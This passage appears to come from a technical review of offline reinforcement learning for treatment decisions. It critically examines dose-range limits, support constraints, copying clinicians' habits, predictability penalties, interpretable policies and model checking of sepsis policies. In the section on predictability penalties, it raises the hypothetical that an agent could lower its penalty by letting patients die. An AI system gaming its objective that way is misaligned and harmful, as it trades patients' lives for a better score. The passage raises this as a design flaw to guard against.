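The narrow policy has $q = 0$ and never trains on the recorded doses directly. Before each update, the algorithm copies the centre of the wide policy to the narrow one. It then adjusts the narrow policy to reduce

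$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{narrow}}}\big[\ln\pi_{\text{narrow}}(a|s)-\ln\pi_{\text{wide}}(a|s)\big]$$

Both logarithms are finite because the doses come from the narrow policy's range and the wide policy covers every dose. After training, only the narrow policy chooses doses. Training two policies took about 15 hours per million steps, compared with 6 to 8.5 hours for three of the other methods.

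### The treatment simulation

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated treatment task from Li, Zhou and Zhu. Eight numbers describe each patient, and the training data cover 50 patients with 24 decisions each. The narrow policy scored highest over ten runs and settled on a small range of doses. Most of the other policies still spread their doses over a wide range, while one collapsed to almost a single dose.

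Zhu and colleagues say they wrote safety into the reward, so that a high score implies safe treatment, and they warn that this will not hold for every task. It may not hold for this one either, because they describe danger as a total dose above a set threshold, but the reward they print has no threshold and no direct penalty for dose. That reward matches a simulation by Li, Zhou and Zhu, but not the one designed to make high doses toxic.

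Under the printed reward formula, a larger dose can earn more reward. If a patient's eight numbers all start at zero and there is no random noise, a dose of 50 earns 0.44 at the next step, 100 earns 0.65 and 200 earns 0.74. The experiment may have used another formula, but if it used the printed one, the high score is little evidence that the policy avoids toxic doses.

The training data were also unusually favourable, because the simulator drew doses evenly between −100 and 100 and so covered the whole range. The theory of Li, Zhou and Zhu likewise assumes that the policy that produced the records gives every dose some probability in every state. Hospital records lack this coverage because clinicians avoid doses they consider dangerous.

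On nine standard datasets recorded from simulated robots, the method did about as well as the best existing algorithms, and sometimes better. It also roughly matched the wide policy alone, so narrowing the range did not reduce performance there. Replacing the heavy-tailed wide policy with a form of Gaussian lowered scores on nearly every dataset, so much of the method's strength on the robots seems to come from the wide policy.

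### Is a narrow range safer?

A policy with a bounded range cannot give a dose outside that range, which is an advantage over a Gaussian policy. But the range depends on the patient's state, so in an unfamiliar state the network may output a centre of 0.9, and the policy will then give only doses near 0.9. A designer who wants a fixed upper limit still has to impose one separately, for instance with a mask.

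The range can also be in the wrong place, because the narrow policy takes its centre from the wide one, which depends on an estimate of $Q$ that may be wrong. Suppose a patient needs 0.5 and the narrow policy allows only 0.06 to 0.34. It would never give the dose the patient needs, whereas a Gaussian with the same centre would give 0.5 or more once in 740 doses. The parabola can add to the error. If 0.1 and 0.5 are both good doses and 0.3 is a poor one, a single parabola may peak at 0.3. The more general policy of Li, Zhou and Zhu can keep two separate ranges, but the version they implement uses the parabola.

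An agent that learns by trial and error would have trouble discovering such a mistake, because it never tries the doses that would reveal it. An offline agent does not explore during training, so the problem appears later, when a hospital follows the narrow policy and its new records contain no doses outside the range. Weighted importance sampling then cannot evaluate any policy that uses those doses, because it would have to divide by zero. On the old records, the narrow policy has the zero-weight problem described earlier.

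Zhu and colleagues do not establish how much exploration a policy loses when its distribution has no tails. Sampling from the tails of a Gaussian is a poor way to explore in medicine anyway, because it gives patients extreme doses at random. A clinical trial comparing two plausible doses would reveal a misplaced dose range faster and more safely.

### Staying with what clinicians did

A policy can instead rule out actions because the records contain too little evidence about them, whatever their estimated value. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which several sepsis studies use, works this way. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applies a less strict version to children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). An ECMO machine supports a failing heart or lungs by pumping blood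 out of the body, adding oxygen and returning it.

The data cover 78 children for an average of 80 hours each. Every hour, the agent can raise, lower or maintain each of four settings, such as the blood flow and the oxygen supply. The researchers sort the children's hourly states into 100 groups and count how often clinicians took each action in each group. An action has enough support in a group if its count there reaches a threshold of 5, 10 or 15.

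Suppose that in one group clinicians kept the blood flow the same 30 times, raised it 7 times and lowered it 3 times. With a threshold of 5, keeping it the same and raising it have enough support. If raising has the higher $Q$, it receives the combined probability of both, which is 37/40 or 92.5%. Lowering stays at the clinicians' rate of 7.5%. With a threshold of 10, only keeping the flow the same has enough support, so the policy copies the clinicians' frequencies exactly. The algorithm therefore cannot make rare actions more frequent, but it does not remove them as sparsemax would.

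The table gives the value from fitted Q-evaluation and how often the policy's most likely action differed from the clinicians':

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No support limit | −0.18 | 68% |
| Threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitating clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

The unlimited policy's value is the least trustworthy number in the table, because that policy relies most on actions with little data. It is therefore uncertain whether the limit sacrifices most of the possible gain, as it appears to. Low disagreement with clinicians is also weak evidence of safety, because they left the settings unchanged most of the time. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither measure establishes clinical safety.

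The thresholds are also low. Each training set has about 4,200 hours, an average of 42 per group, so an action that clinicians take in 10% of hours appears only about four times per group. Five occurrences may also all come from one child, because the method counts hours rather than patients.

### Copying poor practice

If clinicians habitually undertreat some patients, an agent that stays close to their choices will undertreat them too. Nambiar and colleagues' agent chose among 13 options for treating type 2 diabetes, such as keeping the current treatment, raising a dose or adding a drug. The researchers found likely undertreatment in the records of 71,863 patients in Singapore. Clinicians made no change at 51.2% of visits where HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, was above the 7% target. Some clinicians probably had good reasons, but the researchers suspect that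 others lacked the time or expertise to step up treatment.

Conservative Q-learning mostly reproduced this pattern. It stepped up treatment at 37.8% of the visits with high HbA1c, slightly less often than the clinicians' 40.3%. Nambiar and colleagues then resampled the training data so that every action appeared equally often:

| Policy | Treatment stepped up when HbA1c was high | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated value |
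|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 40.3% | 100% | −6.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 37.8% | 62.5% | 3.7 |
| With a weaker penalty on unusual actions | 57.5% | 50.7% | 5.5 |
| With resampling | 76.1% | 41.3% | 5.7 |
| Double deep Q-network | 97.5% | 1.5% | −3.1 |

The algorithm in the last row had no protection against overrating unusual actions. It nearly always stepped up treatment, yet its estimated value was much lower, so a policy shouldn't be judged only by how often it steps up treatment.

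Resampling corrects an imbalance in the data but doesn't distinguish good prescribing habits from bad ones. It made the rarest action up to 776 times as common in training, so a few unusual cases had a large influence. It also made the policy less likely to follow guidelines against starting sulphonylureas, a class of diabetes drug, in patients over 70. Conservative Q-learning followed this rule 98.7% of the time without resampling and 93.1% with it. A filter can enforce such rules afterwards. With a filter, the resampled policy still stepped up treatment at 68.5% of visits with high HbA1c, but its estimated value fell to 4.7.

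### Common actions that lead to uncommon states

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, raise a different objection. A limit on actions checks each decision separately, but a series of ordinary decisions can lead to a state that the records hardly cover. For example, clinicians may often give a litre of fluid in four hours, but an agent that does so twelve times in a row gives the patient 12 litres in two days.

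Their remedy is a "guardian", a classifier that learns which combinations of state and action are typical of the records. The agent trains in a patient model built from the same records and incurs a cost whenever it leaves the typical region. A constraint limits the expected total of these costs. Yan and colleagues tested the guardian on 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis:

| Algorithm | Agreement, no guardian | Agreement, guardian | Estimated mortality, no guardian | Estimated mortality, guardian |
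|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| TRPO with a patient model | 0.004% | 57.1% | – | 2.3% |
| CPO with a patient model | 0.004% | 54.9% | – | 1.4% |

Without the guardian, the two agents trained in the patient model almost never agreed with clinicians. The guardian limits both states and actions, and these agents had no other limit on unusual actions, so their improvement with it does not show that limiting states was the reason. Conservative Q-learning is the better test because it already discourages unusual actions. Plots of patients' predicted states show that it still led to many states unlike those in the records, and that adding the guardian prevented most of these. However, the estimated mortality for conservative Q-learning rose slightly with the guardian.

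The clinicians' estimated mortality was 6.3%, so the CPO agent with the guardian appears to prevent more than three quarters of deaths. Such a large effect from changing only fluids and vasopressors is hard to believe. Staying within familiar states makes the patient model more accurate, but it doesn't correct for clinicians giving different treatments to patients who were sicker in ways that weren't recorded.

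The guardian can also preserve poor practice. Yan and colleagues point out that clinicians' individual decisions may be safe without adding up to the best long-term treatment, and they want the agent to find better combinations while staying within what is familiar. But the best results may be unfamiliar. If most patients in a clinic stay above their glucose target, well-controlled patients are unusual, and a limit on unusual states could discourage the agent from treating anyone that well.

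## Auditing treatment policies that use few actions

Designers also limit actions in the hope of making a policy easier to audit. The argument rests on three claims, each of which has exceptions: a policy with few actions is more predictable, people can check a predictable policy more easily, and checking uncovers unsafe behaviour before it harms patients.

### Two doses can be harder to forecast than many

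A policy that uses only a few doses can be harder to predict than one that uses many. Suppose a patient's true level of some substance is steady at 4.0, and measurement error spreads the readings evenly between 3.9 and 4.1. One policy gives 5 units of a drug if the reading is below 4 and 11 units otherwise. An observer who knows only the true level cannot tell which dose comes next, and a wrong guess is off by 6 units. Another policy gives a dose equal to twice the reading, which can be anything from 7.8 to 8.2 units, so a guess of 8 is never off by more than 0.2.

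If the true level rises to 5, the two-dose policy always gives 11 units and becomes the easier one to forecast. An observer who sees the reading itself can forecast both policies exactly. The comparison also depends on how errors are scored. If only exact forecasts counted as correct, an observer would be right half the time about the two-dose policy and almost never about the other.

Researchers use at least three measures that bear on predictability:

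- Policy entropy is the randomness of the choice in a given state, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log_2\pi(a|s)$. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same dose in that state, 1 bit if it tosses a coin between two, and about 4.6 bits if it picks evenly among 25.
- The switching rate is Chen and colleagues' oscillation ratio, the share of steps at which the action changes.
- The entropy rate of the states is the average uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the earlier ones.

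The table compares four policies. The observer knows the policy and the past doses but not the current reading.

| Policy | Policy entropy | Switching rate | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 units | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Alternates between 5 and 11 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 or 11, depending on a noisy reading at the threshold | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 or 11, by coin toss | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

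The entropy rate is not in the table because it also depends on the patient. A patient may deteriorate unpredictably on a constant dose of 5 units, or stay stable on a dose that follows every change in their condition.

### Reading low entropy as steady treatment

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, trained policies to choose among five treatments for simulated patients. Their own policy, which uses batch-constrained Q-learning, had an action entropy of 0.387, compared with 0.412 to 0.481 for three standard algorithms and 0.906 for conservative Q-learning. They interpret the low entropy as a sign of decisive control "without unnecessary action switching", but they do not report how often any policy switched treatments.

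It is also unclear what the figure measures. Qin and colleagues define it as average policy entropy, but their policy always picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, so its entropy in each state should be zero. The figure may instead describe how evenly the policy uses the five treatments overall. If so, a policy that gives one treatment at 87 of 100 steps and another at 13 has an entropy of about 0.39, using natural logarithms. The patient changes treatment at most twice if the 13 steps are consecutive, but can change up to 26 times if they are spread out.

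The study also provides no evidence that low entropy made treatment safer. Qin and colleagues checked every recommendation against rules on vital signs and contraindications, and all five policies passed 99.9% of the time, including the one with the highest entropy.

### Training an agent to be predictable

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise the entropy rate itself. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), maximises

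$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar h^\pi$$

where $\bar h^\pi$ is the entropy rate of the states under policy $\pi$ and $k$ is the price of unpredictability.

The entropy rate is awkward to use as a reward because it depends partly on the policy's own random choices. PARL replaces it with the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the action is known. The PARL paper proves that a deterministic policy that minimises this simpler quantity also minimises the true entropy rate. In practice, the agent trains a network to predict the next state, and large prediction errors raise the penalty.

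In one test, a robot had to reach a goal on a grid where much of the ground was slippery and could spin it in a random direction. Standard agents crossed the slippery part, while PARL agents consistently went around it. In another test, the agent could switch off moving obstacles, which reduced its reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. PARL agents consistently switched them off. This extra action made them more predictable, contrary to the assumption behind using few actions.

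The table shows the trade-off on three simulated robots, with the average return first and the entropy rate second. The policies ran without random choices. A lower entropy rate means more predictable behaviour, and the rate can be negative because the states are continuous.

| $k$ | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard PPO) | 3,145 / 0.74 | 3,014 / 0.52 | 5,192 / 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 / −0.16 | 3,185 / 0.27 | 5,116 / 0.27 |
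| 0.1 | 2,279 / −0.20 | 2,634 / −0.41 | 5,342 / 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 / −1.51 | 1,612 / −4.77 | 5,687 / −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 / −1.98 | 1,218 / −6.44 | 4,463 / −0.97 |

A small penalty made all three robots more predictable with little or no loss of return, although returns varied so much that the small gains mean little. The largest penalty cut the return by about 60% for Walker and Ant. Ant's episodes lasted longer, so it probably avoided falling by hardly moving.

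The experiments also show that a policy with no randomness can still produce unpredictable behaviour. DDPG, a standard algorithm, learns policies that make no random choices, so their policy entropy is zero. On HalfCheetah, DDPG earned nearly the same return as a version of PARL (10,830 against 11,134), but its entropy rate was 3.84, against −0.02 for PARL. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate this rate from the logarithm of the squared prediction error, so the gap corresponds to squared errors about 47 times as large for DDPG.

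Predictable behaviour was not always cautious. The PARL agents slowed down and stopped overtaking on a simulated highway, but at a roundabout they kept up a constant high speed to get through it quickly. One of them had an entropy rate of −2.13 but a reward of only 18.0, while another agent in the same test earned 29.3.

Penalising unpredictability could be dangerous in medicine, because a patient's state is most predictable after death, and an agent could therefore reduce its penalty by letting patients die. The proofs for PARL avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always return to every state, which is false in a hospital because death is irreversible. A designer would need to penalise death heavily or apply the penalty only while the patient is alive.

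### What a check has to find

An average measure of predictability can hide the rare, dangerous situation that an auditor needs to find. If a policy picks one fixed dose in 999 of 1,000 equally common situations and chooses at random among 25 doses in the last, its average entropy is under 0.005 bits.

Auditors also need a standard to compare the policy with. A policy of never treating patients is easy to predict, but recognising that it is unsafe requires knowing who needs treatment. In aviation, the researchers who verified ACAS X had a clear standard because they could calculate whether two aircraft would come too close. In medicine, auditors can compare a policy with standard care or use a model to predict patients' outcomes.

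### Changing only a few of the clinicians' weights

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, make the comparison with standard care as short as possible. Their policy decides whether to give a treatment, such as a vasopressor, from a weighted sum of the patient's measurements $s$:

$$\pi_\beta(\text{treat}|s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta^\top s}}$$

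They first fit weights $b$ to the clinicians' decisions, then choose new weights $\beta$ to maximise

$$V(\beta) - \lambda\sum_k |\beta_k - b_k|$$

where $V$ is the estimated value. The absolute penalty leaves many of the weights at the clinicians' values.

Suppose the clinicians' weights are −1.0 for blood pressure and 0.5 for lactate, and the new policy changes only the blood pressure weight, to −1.4. For a patient with average lactate and blood pressure one standard deviation below average, the probability of treatment rises from 73% to 80%. If the patient's blood pressure is instead one standard deviation above average, the probability falls from 27% to 20%. An auditor then only has to consider whether blood pressure should count for more.

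The policies differ in only a few weights here, but treatment may still be frequent. The policy chooses between two actions whatever $\lambda$ is, and changing one weight can lead to more treatment for many patients. The audit is short because the policy is a simple formula and most of it is already familiar.

The penalty needs to limit the size of the weight changes as well as their number. Without a penalty, the best policy either always or never treats a given kind of patient, which pushes the weights towards infinity. A fixed penalty for each changed weight would not prevent this. Changing only the blood pressure weight, from −1 to −1,000, would leave lactate with no effect on treatment for almost all patients. Weisenthal and colleagues chose the absolute penalty because it limits both the size and the number of changes.

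To set $\lambda$, a designer picks a minimum acceptable value for the policy and a desired number of changed weights. The method then looks for the policy that meets the minimum, comes closest to that number, and stays as near to standard care as possible. The researchers suggest allowing very few changes in intensive care, where blood pressure can affect survival within minutes, and more in routine care.

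They tested this on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients with nine measurements each. As $\lambda$ rose, the weights on irrelevant measurements returned to the clinicians' values. With a target of one change, the selected policy had one changed weight, averaged over the datasets, although the effect of treatment depended on two measurements. The reward was the final blood pressure, with no penalty for raising it too far. An auditor who looked only at the changed weight could miss that flaw.

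*Inference for relative sparsity* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the method to a series of decisions and adds confidence intervals. An interval makes no sense for a weight that tends to infinity, so the method also penalises the overall distance from the clinicians' policy, which keeps the best weights finite. It uses one part of the data to select which weights may change and another to estimate them, because testing a change on the same data used to select it would make the result look too certain. The intervals describe the best policy at a chosen distance from standard care, so if the designer allows a larger distance, the weights and their intervals change.

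An auditor can compare the weights without a model of how patients respond to treatment, because neither version needs one. The claim that the new weights are better is less secure, because it relies on importance sampling, which assumes the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The comparison also requires that a weighted sum describes clinicians' decisions well, which the researchers recommend checking on patients left out of the fitting.

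### Copying clinicians with short decision trees

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, use decision trees, which an auditor can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree predicts whether clinicians will switch a patient's treatment, and another predicts what they will switch to. If $p_{\text{switch}}$ is the output of the first tree and $q$ the output of the second after ruling out the current treatment, the probability of treatment $a$ is

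$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \big(1-p_{\text{switch}}\big)\,\mathbb{1}[a=a_{\text{prev}}] + p_{\text{switch}}\,q(a|s)$$

Suppose the chance of a switch is 7%, and the second tree gives the current drug 20%, drug B 60% and drug C 20%. Excluding the current drug and rescaling gives B 75% and C 25%. The patient then has a 93% chance of staying on the current drug, a 5.25% chance of moving to B and a 1.75% chance of moving to C. The formula has the same form as the inertia controller for driving agents, but here the data determine how often to repeat an action.

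The new policy chooses the most common treatment in each state. A less strict version keeps the $k$ most common treatments and assigns all others a probability of exactly zero, like the policies in the previous section.

Matsson and colleagues tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who could receive eight kinds of treatment, and on the first 24 hours of 11,482 sepsis cases, with the usual 25 dose combinations. They also added a tree for the first treatment decision. For arthritis, this raised the accuracy score from 92.0 for a single tree to 94.9, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A neural network that used the whole patient history scored 91.8. For sepsis, separating the decisions did not help, probably because doses change every few hours, while patients often stay on the same arthritis drug for months.

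In the table, higher values are better. The effective sample size (ESS) shows how many patients the estimate really uses.

| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: ESS | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among those three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
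| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Cutting the sepsis policy from three treatments per state to one made it simpler to read, but also reduced its effective sample size by a factor of ten. The records therefore contain much less evidence about how well it works. Random treatment has the highest estimated value for sepsis, which shows how unreliable these estimates are when the effective sample is tiny.

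An auditor can follow each branch of the trees and compare it with a guideline. In arthritis, for instance, patients taking no disease-modifying drug or only a conventional one were more likely to switch when their disease was more active. The most common first treatment also matched the guidelines. This check does not depend on a patient model, but it only shows that the policy resembles usual care. That includes any habitual undertreatment, which Nambiar and colleagues suspected in diabetes.

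The apparent gain over clinicians in arthritis is 1.8 points on a disease activity scale where a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. Some of this gain may come from confounding, since patients often stay on a drug because it works, and those whose treatment matches a policy of staying may have done better anyway. The trees account for recorded disease activity, but not for everything a doctor notices.

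Separating the decision to switch also lets designers change how often the policy switches. When Matsson and colleagues raised the probability of switching in arthritis treatment, estimated disease activity fell in most versions of the policy, but the estimates became much less certain. The result is therefore weak evidence for switching more. It is still a reason not to treat a low switching rate as a sign of safety, because some patients may be staying on drugs that do not help them.

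### Calculating what happens to patients

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) calculates the results of a policy instead of reading its rules. The COOL-MC tool checks trained policies using model checking, which computes the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model. Gross's model is ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Zhang and Mi also used, as did Alif and colleagues. Its 716 patient states come from the records of about 17,000 patients.

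COOL-MC starts with a newly admitted patient, gets a dose from the policy, and adds every state that may follow, with its probability. It repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach. In a toy example from Gross, the first treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second decision with probability 0.7. The second treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8. The overall survival probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

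In the full benchmark, the best possible policy has a survival rate of 87.5% and the worst 63.3%. Gross trained a network to copy the best policy, then trained it further with a filter that replaced any suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The resulting policy also had a survival rate of 87.5%. The audit looked at how it achieved this:

| Treatment | Share of states where the policy chooses it | Share of patients |
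|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.6% survive without ever being treated |
| Maximum fluid, no vasopressor | 20.4% | 54.1% receive it at some point |
| Maximum fluid and maximum vasopressor | 2.8% | 10.3% receive it at some point |

The most aggressive treatment is assigned in few states, but one patient in ten receives it, so an auditor who only counted states would underestimate how many patients it affects.

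COOL-MC also revealed a possible weakness that can't be seen from the survival rate alone. Gross removed one input at a time and recalculated survival. Removing the fluid dose from the previous four hours lowered survival the most, and this dose was the most influential input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, the policy could be easy to forecast because it neglects the patient's condition, which would be worrying. A more harmless explanation is that the network may use the fluid dose mainly to tell states apart, since each state has one fixed set of 47 measurements.

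Using few different treatments did little to make this audit easier. Fixing one treatment per state reduced the model from 112,821 possible transitions to 35,045, but a policy that used all 25 treatments across different states would get a similar reduction. A policy that chooses among several treatments in the same state would need more transitions. A penalty for changing treatment can make the audit larger. COOL-MC requires a policy that depends only on the current state, so if the policy also depends on the exact previous treatment, the state has to include that treatment. With 25 treatments, this could multiply the number of states by up to 25.

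The calculations are exact only for the benchmark, whose transitions come from care between 2001 and 2012. The invented outcomes that Alif and colleagues criticised probably help explain why 63.3% of patients survive under even the worst policy. If those outcomes make a harmful treatment look safe, model checking will return a survival rate that is exact for the benchmark but wrong for real patients. A safety case that used these figures would need separate evidence that the patient model is accurate.

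The tool is more convincing for questions about the policy's own choices. Gross suggests asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report the answer. An auditor does not need to trust the survival estimates to list the low-pressure states where the policy withholds vasopressors, but the probability that a patient reaches one of those states still depends on the model.

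### No tests with human auditors

None of the published studies described here measures how quickly or accurately people audit a policy. Matsson and colleagues assess the trees by their accuracy and estimated value, and Gross offers COOL-MC as a tool for clinicians but did not test it with any. Weisenthal and colleagues hypothesise that few, small changes help clinicians adopt a policy. PARL uses a neural network as the observer that predicts the agent. Qin and colleagues' system queries an expert at 13% of steps, but the expert is a program.

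In a direct test, researchers would give clinicians policies with known faults, such as withholding vasopressors from one group of patients in shock. Some clinicians would review a version that chooses among 25 doses and others a version that chooses among five, with the same faults and similar estimated returns. The researchers could then compare how many faults each group found, how long the reviews took, and how many safe recommendations each group wrongly rejected. Some of the faults should be rare, because reviewers who have seen the same sensible recommendation a hundred times may stop looking closely.
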